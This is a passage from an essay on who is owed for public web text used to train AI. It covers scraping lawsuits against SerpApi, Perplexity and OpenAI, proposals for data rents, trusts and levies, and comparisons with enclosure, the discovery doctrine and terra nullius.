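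A paywall does control access. Crawlers usually can't pass one without login details, and Ropes & Gray say that getting around a password may also violate the anti-hacking statute that hiQ probably did not break. But a paywall protects authors by taking their work off the open web, which may suit a newspaper with subscribers but doesn't help a volunteer who wants strangers to find her answer.

### One barrier, two results

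Tests that distinguish people from bots leave a page open to human readers while blocking software. Google uses one, called SearchGuard, to protect its search results. SerpApi, a small company, allegedly disguises its automated searches as human ones and sells the results. Reddit and Google have both sued it under the DMCA, with opposite outcomes so far.

Reddit sued in New York in October 2025, alleging that Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, used SerpApi to collect Reddit posts from Google's results instead of buying a licence. Reddit (2025) said in its complaint that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told the company to stop. In July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA claims proceed. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that anyone may read. Engelmayer answered that a door with facial recognition still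 controls access to a house even though it opens for the residents. The case was still in progress that November (Law360, *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*).

In July, a California federal judge dismissed Google's complaint against SerpApi because Google had not plausibly shown that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose work appeared in the search results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Google lost again in November, when the court gave it 21 days to amend its complaint (Schwartz 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

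Both cases involved the same barrier, the same scraper and the same kind of page. Engelmayer distinguished them by pointing to Reddit's more detailed account of its agreement with Google, which required protection against unauthorised access. Reddit's users had given Reddit rights over their posts. In principle, this reasoning helps the authors' case, because a barrier around public text gets its legal force from the people who own the text, and a company that only displays the text can't create that force by installing a barrier.

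Engelmayer also dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, holding that they were in substance copyright claims. Stein had treated Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim the same way. Thompson allowed Reddit to keep both kinds of claim against Anthropic, so American judges do not yet agree on how much a website can demand beyond what copyright gives.

In 2024, Canadian news publishers including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, Postmedia and CBC/Radio-Canada combined nearly all these theories in one suit against OpenAI in Ontario. Stephens's *No Surprise* lists their claims as copyright infringement, circumvention of technological protections, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in the United States. In November 2025 an Ontario judge ruled that the province's courts could hear it, though Sookman notes that she did not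 decide whether the alleged copying falls within the territorial reach of Canadian copyright law.

The Canadian Press, one of the plaintiffs, reported in *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) that the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal in November 2026. Two years after the publishers sued, no judge has ruled on whether OpenAI wronged them. Four of Canada's largest publishers filed a similar suit against Anthropic on October 6, 2026. According to PayAuthors' report on the filing (2026), they allege that the company scraped their sites without a licence to train Claude and is still doing so.

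### Who ends up with the right

All the plaintiffs in these cases are companies. Critics of the property view consider this its greatest weakness, because the people who write a text often do not own it. American law treats an employer as the author of what its staff write on the job, so a newspaper usually owns its reporters' articles. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross, a dispute over copying to train a legal research tool, the plaintiff was the publisher, not the lawyers who wrote its case summaries.

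Forum users keep the copyright in their posts, but the platform controls access and negotiates the licences. Reddit licenses posts to Google and OpenAI. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit sued SerpApi over posts whose copyright belongs to its users. Judge Engelmayer allowed the suit because the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue, and because Reddit had also written tens of thousands of posts itself. SerpApi (2026), defending itself, complained that people had posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith" and that Reddit now wanted to make money from their posts. Solove and Hartzog, who have no stake in the case, similarly observe that in decades of scraping lawsuits, companies have fought one another and judges have rarely heard from the people whose data is at issue.

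Individual authors seldom sue, partly because of American registration rules. Copyright arises automatically, but the owner of an American work cannot sue until the Copyright Office has granted or refused registration. An author who registers before the copying starts, or within three months of publication, can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, and may recover her legal fees. One who registers later can claim only her proven losses and the copier's profits from her work, both of which would be close to zero for a forum answer.

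A publisher with a legal department can routinely register the copyright in its articles, but a volunteer who has written 400 answers over ten years almost certainly registered none of them. The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic, the lawsuit over pirated books, covered only books whose owners had registered them in time. Foreign authors can sue in American courts without registering, but the limits on damages for unregistered works apply to them too.

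Defenders of authors can reply that a right still exists when it is expensive to enforce, just as tenants who can't afford lawyers still have tenancies. Legislators could also fix much of the enforcement problem by changing the registration rules or making it easier for authors to claim as a group. The platform problem is harder to fix, since it comes from contracts that authors sign because everyone they want to reach is on the platform.

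Scholars have long complained that the internet lacks public places, the equivalent of parks and pavements. Nugent argues in *The Unpropertied Internet* (2026) that it also lacks private property in the full sense. Users can build and sell websites and accounts and exclude others from them, but they hold them only through licences and leases from service providers. As more of life moves online, he argues, people will increasingly live as permanent tenants. He compares this with feudalism, Communism and coverture, the old rule that a married woman's property passed into her husband's control. He warns that societies with weak private property have suffered from overused resources, lost privacy and deep inequality. As a remedy, he proposes creating or imitating ownership through regulation, private agreements and technology.

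Nugent writes about accounts and websites, so his argument does not directly address who owns a sentence, but it helps explain why owning one achieves so little. The forum volunteer owns her words but not the page where they appear, the account that shows they are hers or the archive that the platform licenses. If she could move her posts and reputation to another site, Reddit would have to offer her something to stay. But providers already have property rights in their servers and services, and courts have confirmed their power to exclude others, so giving users more ownership would reduce the platforms' rights.

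## The case that public text is a shared heritage

Paul Keller of the European think tank Open Future observed in *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright* (2023) that leaving any single text out of a training set makes no noticeable difference to a language model. But without any texts, a developer would have no model. If it paid each author only for the difference her own text made, the payments would total far less than the whole collection is worth to it.

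Keller and others argue that much of a model's value comes from an accumulated body of writing that no single author, platform or developer made, so developers owe the return to everyone. Some of that writing has no owner to pay, because it is government data or its copyright has expired. Volunteers wrote other parts, such as Wikipedia, and never expected payment. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, call the whole collection the digital commons and define it as humanity's "collective intellectual and cultural contributions" in digital form.

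"Everyone" includes people who have never posted anything online. Their share can't come from labour, as an author's does, so it has to be something like an inheritance. The classic argument for this kind of inheritance is about land.

### Paine's ground-rent

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, wrote *Agrarian Justice* in the winter of 1795–96 and published it after reading the title of a bishop's sermon on God's wisdom in making both rich and poor. He began with a minimum standard that civilization should leave nobody worse off than if they had been born before it. Paine thought millions of poor Europeans fell below that standard.

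Paine argued that because nobody had made the earth, it was in its natural state "the common property of the human race", and everyone was born a joint owner of it. Farming raised the value of land tenfold, and because a farmer can't separate his improvements from the soil, people came to treat the soil as his too. Paine thought the farmer rightfully owned only the improvements. The earth itself still belonged to everyone, so each owner of cultivated land owed the community a "ground-rent".

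Paine proposed a national fund that would pay every person, rich or poor, £15 at age twenty-one and £10 a year from age fifty. He called this "not charity but a right". He didn't blame farm owners or want to break up their farms. He argued that going back to common land was impossible because hunters need about ten times as much land as farmers do, so most people would starve.

The fund would collect the rent when owners died. Paine took the prime minister's estimate that England's property was worth £1.3 billion and assumed that all of it passed to heirs every thirty years, or £43.3 million a year. A tenth of that, plus a second tenth of whatever went to distant relatives or strangers, came to £5.67 million. That would pay 400,000 old people and 90,000 young ones, with about £317,000 left for people who were blind or lame.

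The first half of the argument fits text badly. In Paine's account, land is common property because nobody made it, but people wrote the web. The forum volunteer looks more like his farmer, because she made something useful from a common stock of words and owns that improvement. At most, the ground-rent argument covers the language itself and perhaps works whose authors died long ago.

Paine also applied his tenth to money and goods, but for a different reason. He argued that a man alone on an island, or even a continent, could never become rich, so personal property is "the effect of society" and whoever accumulates it owes part of it back. This argument applies to AI companies as well as it does to any other business, such as a brewery.

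The nineteenth-century American economist Henry George offers a closer comparison, which Chan and Bradley (2023) use for their own proposal in *Reclaiming the digital commons*. George wanted to tax the value of land because he thought the community created it. A plot in the middle of a city is worth more than a field of the same size because of the people who have settled around it. Similarly, a web page is useful for training mainly because billions of other pages exist. George's argument doesn't depend on the text having been owned in common at the start.

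### From ground-rent to data rent

*AI automation is enclosure*, a December 2024 article by Cornell University researcher Jai Vipra, adapts Paine's scheme to AI. Vipra treats the commons as people's ability to earn a living by thinking, or "economically relevant intellectual capacity", rather than as data. People hold this ability in common because they learn from one another and because the economy as a whole determines which skills pay.

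If AI companies automate most intellectual work, people will lose the ability to sell theirs, much as villagers lost the fields they had shared. The villagers could still sell their labour to factories, but under general automation workers would have nothing left that anyone wanted to buy. Vipra concludes that the companies would owe humanity rent for what they had taken over. She accepts the companies' own forecasts for the sake of argument, partly in the hope that they will exaggerate less if large claims imply large taxes.

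Nobody can measure or tax intellectual capacity directly, so data serves as a proxy. Nearly everyone produces data, nobody can isolate the value of one person's data, and models generally improve with more data. Governments would tax developers on each gigabyte they used in training, estimating the amount from computing power where necessary, and would spend the revenue on a universal basic income. Companies would owe the tax even in years when they made a loss.

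Vipra leaves the rate to democratic politics and notes that Paine chose 10 percent fairly arbitrarily. Choosing a rate would be hard, as a rough calculation shows. The Olmo 3 training mix is about 24 terabytes, at four bytes per token. If developers trained a hundred models on that much data each in a year, and the tax had to pay each of 340 million Americans $1,000, the rate would be over $140,000 per gigabyte. The non-profit Allen Institute would owe $3.4 billion for Olmo 3 alone. A tax on volume would also be the same for a model that nobody uses as for one that replaces a million workers, if both were trained on the same amount of data.

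Data may also be a poor proxy for what Vipra wants to tax. If developers learn to train on much less of it, the revenue would shrink while the job losses continued. Vipra acknowledges this, and also leaves open how the scheme would work between countries. The leading companies are American, while many of the people who label their data live in poorer countries and earn very little. An American tax that funded payments only to Americans would give these workers nothing, and a worldwide tax might encourage countries to collect too much data.

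### What the enclosures took

Vipra and many others describe AI as a new enclosure. In preindustrial England a lord usually owned the common, but villagers had rights to graze animals, grow food and gather firewood there. Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, landowners fenced off much of this land as private property, often with Parliament's help, and villagers lost those rights. In an anonymous rhyme, the law punishes whoever steals a goose from the common but spares the villain who "steals the common from off the goose".

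According to Boyle (2002), in *Fencing off ideas*, many economic historians reply that a single owner had reason to drain the fields and not overgraze them, so England produced more food and fewer people starved. The size of that gain is disputed. Vipra cites a study of land values from 1500 to 1912 that puts the net improvement in efficiency at 3 or 4 percent at most.

Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, argued that a second enclosure was under way, this time of a "commons of the mind". His examples were patents on genes and business methods, longer copyright terms and new rights over databases. He also pointed to a patient, Moore, whose doctors had developed a valuable cell line from his spleen. The California Supreme Court held that Moore had no property rights in the cells, because such rights would make it harder for scientists to share them, yet it approved of the doctors' patent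 on the cell line.

A developer that wants text to be free to collect but its own model to be protected is in much the same position as Moore's doctors. But Boyle's argument is awkward for authors too, because the enclosers in his history are people who extend property over things that used to be free. By that definition, a new right to charge for training would be another enclosure, even if a novelist held it.

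Peter Williams, an astronomer at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, thinks copyright only partly resembles enclosure, because stronger copyright may have helped some people go on writing and did not clearly destroy anyone's way of life (*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, 2026). Williams considers AI a closer match, but concedes that in a "limited view" it leaves the existing commons untouched, since the companies build something new and every scientific paper stays where it was.

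The resemblance Williams sees is partly about money. AI companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while Williams estimates that the people who built the commons can so far expect low billions, mostly from the $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic. The resemblance is also about the work of maintaining a commons. Journals, open-source software projects and Wikipedia depend on people who sort good contributions from bad, and many of them now face a flood of careless machine-written submissions. Williams accepts that AI also adds to the commons, including new results in mathematics.

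"Enclosure" is a misleading word for copying. Enclosure stopped English villagers from grazing their cows, whereas scraping a web page doesn't stop anyone from reading it. The word fits Vipra's prediction about jobs better, because people would lose something they had. It may also fit if website owners respond to scrapers by closing pages to everyone. Another complaint is that people's work is reused without following the rules. Creative Commons' *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026) warns that people are losing the instinct to share because reuse has become a free-for-all. When chatbots repeat what they learned from Wikipedia, for example, they often omit the credit that the licence requires.

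### The price of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the training set of each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed with no allowance for time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries.

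At that rate, a word costs about a fifth of a cent, a 2,000-word blog post about $4 and a novel $150. By the same method, the Olmo 3 mix costs roughly $9.5 billion. The text cost more than the training for every model, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately kept their estimate low. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition. Even so, the estimated cost exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies they checked, and exceeded all of it for three. AI companies' revenues have grown quickly since, so these comparisons are probably out of date.

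The calculation shows that developers received an enormous amount of human work for almost nothing, but it is less useful for deciding what they owe. It values every word equally, whether it comes from an advertisement or a physics textbook. It also ignores what writers have already received, such as a reporter's salary. And because text is non-rival, many developers can use the same article, so if a hundred of them each paid the full cost of writing it, the work would be paid for a hundred times.

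Williams goes further and concludes from the result that the text supplies most of a model's value. That doesn't follow, because the cost of replacing something can be far higher or lower than the value it adds. Williams also notes that companies train on much the same public text, but this counts against the conclusion, because text they all have can't explain why some of their models are much better than others. A model needs both the text and the engineering, and no calculation cleanly divides the credit between them.

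The study also supports a somewhat different conclusion from Paine's, that if developers owe money for labour, they owe it to the writers rather than to everyone. Kandpal and Raffel want to pay contributors, perhaps through royalties, but that would require identifying them, which a shared fund avoids.

### A trust that sells access

Chan and colleagues want a national public trust to control the supply of training data. Its trustees would scrape the internet, license the collection to commercial developers and take a percentage of the revenue from their models. The money could support artists and others whose work the models replace, or go to the public in what Chan and Bradley call a "Digital Commons Dividend". Researchers and search engines would not have to pay.

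Developers can already get most of this text for free, so the trust would need some hold over them. Chan and colleagues reject a ban on scraping, because archivists and researchers scrape too. They would instead use incentives and regulation to get developers to sign contracts promising to train only on the trust's data, and they suggest ways to check:

- The trust plants secret question-and-answer pairs in the data. A model trained on the data should know the answers.
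- The developer hands over copies of the weights saved during training, and the trust re-runs parts of the training to see whether it gets the same result.
- The company that rents out the computers confirms that the model on sale is the one the trust examined.

The authors admit that they don't know whether any planting method would work reliably, that nobody has proved the second check secure against cheating, and that the third fails if a developer runs the model on its own machines without showing anyone the weights. They also warn that the trust would lose bargaining power if developers could train on machine-made text, which some corpora, such as JoyAI's, already contain. They suggest that governments might strengthen the trust by making companies such as Google transfer their users' data to it. But people's emails are not public text, and it is hard to see how they could be a heritage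 that belongs to everyone.

### A levy on sales

As an alternative, Keller (2025) proposes a levy in *Beyond AI and copyright*. Companies would pay a share of their revenue from commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The money would go to authors and publishers, and also to libraries, public broadcasters, open projects such as Wikipedia, and publicly funded AI models. The levy would not require anyone to know what a model was trained on.

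Keller would charge companies when they sell an AI service. This avoids having to price texts at the training stage and exempts academic research and free open models. In Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons*, he argues that the money must reach contributors outside the copyright system, and he criticises India's proposed licence because it would pay only registered rights holders.

Keller acknowledged in Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) that the rate is still undecided. He was responding to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, who had suggested an interim fee of 5 to 7 percent of generative AI companies' worldwide revenue, to be paid to copyright holders. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI developer Mistral, also proposed a revenue-based levy, which would apply to all commercial AI providers in Europe, according to ITPro's *Mistral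 CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. He considers the present opt-out rules unworkable, and a levy that covered foreign companies would also cost his competitors money.

A levy is far easier to collect than a data rent or a trust's royalties, but dividing the money is difficult. Keller accepts that choosing who counts as a contributor is a political decision. A European levy would also tend to pay European institutions for writing from all over the world, so he wants part of it to support international cultural projects.

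### Whether a shared origin creates a debt

Kandpal and Raffel supply a good counterexample to their own position. Nobody thinks that a software engineer who earns a raise by using what she learned from a blog post owes the blogger part of her salary. She also owes no payment to the people who developed English or arithmetic, although she needs both to do her job.

One reply is that readers usually contribute something in return. The engineer may answer other people's questions or write a post herself. An AI company draws on nearly everyone's writing at once and sells the result, which is a much less even exchange. But this reply depends on how much the company gives back, and the origin of the text doesn't determine that.

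The counterexample does fit Paine's second argument, under which everyone who grows rich, whether from software or beer, owes something to society. That argument supports ordinary taxes, but each proposal for a special charge on AI needs a further reason. Vipra's is that AI may take people's jobs. Chan and colleagues add damage to the commons, and Keller says that someone has to pay for the institutions that produce new knowledge. If those predictions are wrong, shared origin alone does not mean that AI companies owe more than breweries do.

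AI companies and their employees already pay taxes. Defenders of a levy can answer that a company with little or no profit pays little corporation tax, and that the money goes to the governments of the countries where the company reports its profits, not to the people around the world whose writing it used. These are good reasons to change corporation tax, but they don't show that taxation is the wrong way to settle the debt, and Paine himself proposed to collect ground-rent through a tax on inheritance.

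Companies can also reply that they repay the public by offering a useful tool cheaply or for free. This reply is stronger than it may seem, because a 6 percent levy on $100 billion of revenue would raise $6 billion, or about 75 cents a year per person worldwide, and many people would gladly pay more than that to use a chatbot. The small sum per person also helps explain why Keller wants to fund institutions rather than individuals.

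Free access is only a partial answer, because a company can withdraw it. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) expect free access to shrink as demand strains energy supplies and networks. They compare AI with public libraries, which lend books to people who can't afford them, and want access to AI to be a legal right. If developers owe everyone a return, guaranteed access might be a better form of it than cash.

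### Authors who want to refuse

Under Paine's scheme, nobody could withdraw a share of the earth from the common stock. If text is a heritage in the same sense, a writer might receive a payment when her work is used to train a model, but she seems to have no more right to refuse that use than a landowner has to refuse to pay ground-rent.

Most supporters of the shared-heritage view avoid this result. Keller's 2023 proposal paired the levy with a right to opt out of training, and he would still let publishers set terms for chatbots that fetch their pages to answer a question. Chan and colleagues would ask users of sites that restrict copying to opt in. Vipra, in a later essay for Bot Populi, is more willing to replace copyright with collective rights, but doesn't say whether an individual could stay out.

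Keller's observation about scale is a good reason to respect refusals. If removing one text makes no difference to a model, the public loses almost nothing by honouring one author's refusal. It loses more if most authors refuse, or if a few authors who hold most of the writing on some subject refuse. The public's interest is then much stronger, at least in facts and research, though hardly in a man's account of his own addiction.

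Groups can also have reasons to refuse. Another contributor to the Bot Populi series wants training data to be managed collectively, with communities able to give or withhold consent. If an outsider posts a community's traditional story online, the community may object that the story was never humanity's to share, and may not want payment from a fund for all humanity.

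## Who decides that something is unclaimed: the discovery doctrine

Indigenous communities have particular reason to be suspicious when outsiders call something unowned or common to everyone, because European governments used such claims to take their land. Several scholars argue that AI developers now treat online text and data in much the same way. These scholars usually invoke two colonial ideas, the discovery doctrine and terra nullius, which writers often treat as one. Truthout's *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data*, for example, describes Britain's claim that Australia was no one's land and calls that claim the Doctrine of Discovery, "a colonial version of 'finders, keepers.'"

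The discovery doctrine was a rule among European powers about which of them could acquire land from the people living on it, while terra nullius was a claim that the land had no owner to acquire it from.

### What the popes granted

In the 1450s Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to conquer Muslims and "pagans", seize their lands and goods, and enslave them permanently. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's exhibit *Pope Nicolas V and the Portuguese Slave Trade* notes that the Portuguese could seldom do this by force. The slave raider Nuno Tristão died with most of his crew off present-day Senegal, and later merchants mostly bought captives in existing African markets. But the papal grant also helped Portugal against other Europeans, because the Church at first reserved the African slave trade for it.

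After Columbus's first voyage, Pope Alexander VI, in *Inter caetera* (1493), granted Spain all the lands found, or still to be found, beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde. He wrote that "very many peoples living in peace" were there, and he granted Spain their cities and villages along with the land. He exempted only land that a Christian king or prince already possessed at Christmas 1492, so possession by non-Christians did not count.

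Outsiders could sometimes make claims that Europeans would consider if they met the Europeans' own test. The rulers of Kongo, in West Central Africa, for example, adopted Christianity, and in the 1520s their king used his standing as a Christian to press Portugal to limit the slave trade from his country.

Some Europeans rejected the test at the time. Pope Paul III declared in 1537 that Indigenous peoples must not lose their liberty or property, "even though they be outside the Christian faith". In 1539 the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that discovery gave Spain no title to the Indies, because the lands already had owners. He used the Roman idea of res nullius, a thing nobody owns, to limit what Spain could take.

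### What discovery gave the discoverer

In 1773 and 1775, groups of British subjects bought enormous tracts near the Ohio River from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations for $24,000 and $31,000. The chiefs negotiated in public over weeks, with sworn interpreters. The United States later granted some of the same land to another man, and the buyers' successors sued him. Both sides agreed, for the purposes of the case, that the two nations had owned the land outright and that the sales were fair.

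The buyers' side lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh* (1823), usually called Johnson v. M'Intosh. Chief Justice John Marshall began by saying that title to land depends entirely on the law of the nation where it lies, by which he meant the United States, not the Illinois. He explained that European governments had all wanted the same continent and had needed a rule to keep them from fighting over it. Under that rule, the government whose subjects discovered a territory gained title to it against every other European government, and only that government could buy the land from the inhabitants or conquer it.

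Marshall said that the inhabitants kept a "legal as well as just claim" to stay on the land and use it as they wished, but could no longer choose whom to sell it to. Because the United States had inherited Britain's exclusive right to buy the land, an American court would not uphold a private purchase against a grant from the government.

A discovering nation's right was valuable even before any of its people had settled. Marshall described the United States, in the Louisiana Purchase, as buying from France a country almost entirely occupied by tribes "who are in fact independent". France had sold the right to deal with those tribes without competition from other powers. The tribes could refuse to sell their land, at least until an army conquered them, but they couldn't legally seek a better offer from another power.

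Marshall did not claim that the rule was just and called the idea of turning the discovery of an inhabited country into conquest "extravagant", but he reasoned that most Americans' property now depended on the rule and that "the courts of the conqueror" could not question it. He also excused the Europeans by describing Native people as "fierce savages" who lived by war and hunting. That description is hard to reconcile with the agreed facts of the case, in which the chiefs settled the sale at public meetings held over a month.

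Johnson v. M'Intosh is still good law, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. The Supreme Court invoked the discovery doctrine in 2005, when it refused to let the Oneida Indian Nation revive its sovereignty over land in New York State that it had bought back.

In March 2023 two Vatican departments repudiated the doctrine in the Holy See's *Joint Statement on the "Doctrine of Discovery"*. They said that the papal documents had "never been considered expressions of the Catholic faith" and that colonial powers had manipulated them, but admitted that the documents did not reflect Indigenous peoples' equal dignity and rights. The repudiation had moral weight but did not change any land titles. Marshall had relied on what European governments did, and he noted that even Spain had not based its claims solely on the pope's grant.

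### How terra nullius fell

International lawyers distinguished between taking over land from an existing holder, by treaty or conquest, and occupying land that belonged to nobody, called terra nullius. A government that occupied terra nullius did not need to buy out anyone's right, not even the reduced right that Marshall left to Native nations.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether Western Sahara was terra nullius (ownerless land) when Spain began colonising it in 1884. In its advisory opinion, *Western Sahara* (1975), the court answered that it was not. The judges found that governments in that period did not generally treat land as ownerless if its people had a social and political organisation, but acquired it through agreements with local rulers. Spain itself had relied on documents signed by the chiefs of coastal tribes. The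 judges did not decide whether such agreements were valid.

Most of the people of Western Sahara were nomads, and the judges described how they shared the desert. Tribes held grazing rights in common. A permanent water-hole generally belonged to the tribe that had opened it, but others could drink there if they followed customs about who went first and how much each took. An outsider who saw strangers drinking freely might have wrongly concluded that nobody owned the water-hole. The judges based their answer on the tribes' political organisation, not on these customs, but the customs offer a useful comparison with the web, where people also leave things open to strangers and still expect them to follow rules.

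Australia's judges took longer to abandon the idea. British colonists there had extended terra nullius to inhabited land by classing its people as too primitive to own it. In 1847 the chief justice of New South Wales held that the Crown owned the colony's unoccupied land because there was "no other proprietor". In 1971 Justice Richard Blackburn heard evidence of Aboriginal law in the Northern Territory and called it "a government of laws, and not of men". He still ruled that he had to treat Australia as having had no settled law in 1788, because earlier judges had made that a question of law, not fact.

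In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia overturned the theory that Indigenous people had no property in their land. Queensland argued that annexing the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait, in 1879 had made the Crown the absolute owner of all the land there. But the Meriam people had gardened it for centuries, held individual plots and passed them on to their children. Justice Gerard Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, called the theory "false in fact and unacceptable in our society".

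Brennan refused to make any people's rights depend on how they ranked against others. He could have ruled that the Meriam, as settled gardeners, ranked higher than other Indigenous Australians and so had rights that the others lacked. The judges held, by six votes to one, that the islanders' title had survived annexation.

Even after Mabo, governments could extinguish native title. The islanders had not challenged Australian sovereignty, and Brennan said a domestic court could not review it anyway. *No Decorous Veil*, a critical article on the judgment, argues that Brennan condemned the enlarged idea of terra nullius as a basis for taking property but left Britain's sovereignty resting on it.

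A government can also undo a court's recognition. In New Zealand, a 2003 ruling confirmed that Māori might still own parts of the foreshore and seabed, and the government promptly passed a law vesting that land in the Crown.

### From land to data

Jordan Loewen-Colón, a scholar of Taíno and Mennonite descent who teaches AI ethics at Queen's University in Canada, uses the phrase "data nullius" for the treatment of people's attention and behaviour as ownerless. In *How Colonial Law Shaped Modern Data Extraction* (2026), a talk published by the podcast Mapping the Doctrine of Discovery, he argues that ideas about ownerless things passed from Roman law through the papal bulls and colonial property law into the law that now governs data. He also argues that in both colonisation and data extraction, the taker treats an existing relationship as legally empty so that a new owner can take over.

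His best evidence for the historical claim comes from genetics. The South African legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argues that when a laboratory sequences a person's genome, the new data file is literally a res nullius, so whoever takes control of it may own it. He adds that the person sequenced has no property claim merely because the data are about them. This argument shows that the Roman category is still in use, but not that it reached data law through the conquest of the Americas. Res nullius is much older than the papal bulls, and Vitoria used it to argue against the conquest.

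The sociologists Couldry and Mejias (2019) argue more broadly, in *Making data colonialism liveable*, that "data colonialism" is a reality, not a metaphor. They define colonialism by its long-term function: to take resources, make the taking seem normal and so supply capitalism with new fuel. Companies now do the same, they argue, by organising daily life so that it produces data that seem to be "just there" for the taking. This definition is broad because it leaves out much of what most people mean by colonialism, including conquest, settlement and foreign rule.

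Julie Cohen, an American legal scholar whom Couldry and Mejias cite, uses the term "biopolitical public domain" for the pool of personal data that companies treat as raw material (biopolitics is the management of whole populations). She argues that calling personal data raw is a legal choice, which lets companies collect the data freely and then guard what they make from it.

These arguments are mostly about clicks, locations, purchases and other traces that people leave without meaning to write anything. Copyright protects none of these, so "ownerless" describes them fairly well. A newspaper article or a forum answer already has an owner, so the colonial comparison has to be tested separately for such text.

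### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison is strongest where the takers' own law decides whether anyone had a claim to what they took. Marshall judged the Illinois nation's sale by the law of the country that wanted the land. When an American developer copies a Kenyan writer's blog onto a server in Virginia, the copying is judged mainly by American law, including the doctrine of fair use. The Kenyan writer is in a much better position than the Illinois were, because American copyright protects her work too, but neither she nor her government had any say in what counts as fair use.

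Privacy law contains another such gap. In *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, Solow-Niederman (2026) argues that AI companies exploit the blurred boundary between copyright and information privacy law, partly by using the phrase "publicly available". According to a Jotwell review of her article, applying this phrase to personal information takes it out of privacy law's reach, because the law generally assumes that people have little privacy interest in what anyone can see. The man who described his addiction on a forum cared who read the post and for how long, but the phrase makes that concern legally irrelevant.

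The comparison is weaker for rights against rivals, which were the purpose of the discovery doctrine. Portugal and Spain obtained papal grants to keep competitors away, but a developer that scrapes a page gains no right to stop others from scraping it. Common Crawl publishes its archive for everybody.

A platform such as Reddit is a closer match to Marshall's discoverer, because it negotiates with buyers over posts that its users still own. Loewen-Colón sees hypocrisy in platforms that collected their users' data freely, then called it "our data" when AI companies began collecting it too. But Reddit's users may still license their own words to anyone else, which the Illinois could not do with their land. The users lack other buyers because a single forum answer is worth almost nothing on its own.

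The losses differ even more. Native nations lost homes, hunting grounds and the means of feeding themselves, often in war. An author whose work is scraped still has her text, though she may lose readers or income. Calling scraping colonial in this respect risks trivializing dispossession.

Copyright law already recognises authors, and developers concede this when they plead fair use, so it is too strong to say that developers treat the web as terra nullius. Marshall's reduced right of occupancy is a closer parallel, because in both cases the original holder keeps a legal right but cannot refuse a power that the law gives to someone else. Developers are better off in one respect, because a developer that wins on fair use owes the author nothing, while Marshall's discoverer still had to buy or conquer the land.

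Rakesh Kumar, who studies AI infrastructure in Australia, warns that "digital terra nullius" can be too metaphorical or too determinist, and proposes tying the phrase to particular places and times. For text, this suggests looking for cases in which the law doesn't recognize a claim. Communities with traditional knowledge can make that complaint, but most newspapers can't.

### Traditional knowledge online

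Suppose only certain elders may tell a community's story, and only in winter. An anthropologist wrote it down a century ago, and somebody has posted her transcript on an open page. The story has no identifiable author, and the copyright in the transcript has probably expired. American copyright law treats both as public domain, so a developer needs neither permission nor a fair use defence. If she had made the transcript in 1990, it would still be under copyright, but she or her publisher would own that copyright. A developer that paid for every protected text in its corpus would then pay an outsider and not the community.

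The law here closely resembles the law Blackburn faced in 1971. A judge could hear detailed evidence of who may tell the story, when and to whom, accept all of it, and still find no right to enforce. Brennan responded by no longer asking whether a people's institutions looked enough like European ones. On the same reasoning, the lack of a named author shows only that the community's rules don't fit copyright.

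There are good objections to enforcing such rules on everyone. The Meriam title applied to particular islands, but stories spread, and neighbouring peoples often tell versions of the same one. Somebody would have to decide who speaks for the community, including for members who disagree with its elders. Copyright expires so that later writers can build on earlier work, whereas a community's rules may last forever. If every group could control its stories permanently, a government could claim a nation's folk tales and use the claim against satirists or minorities.

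Katharina Ruckstuhl, a scholar from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu, describes an approach that avoids some of these problems. Taonga are treasured things, whether physical, such as a greenstone weapon, or intangible, such as a language or an oral tradition. A taonga belongs to a descent group, and the individuals who hold it act as kaitiaki, or guardians, for later generations. Ruckstuhl reports that some scholars see a data counterpart to terra nullius, "datum nullius", and that Māori now also claim authority over data derived from taonga.

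The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi between Māori chiefs and the British Crown is the legal basis for such claims in New Zealand, but its Māori and English versions differ. In the Māori text, which most of them signed, the chiefs kept full authority over their lands and taonga and gave the Crown a right to govern. In the English text, they gave up sovereignty but kept possession of their lands and other property.

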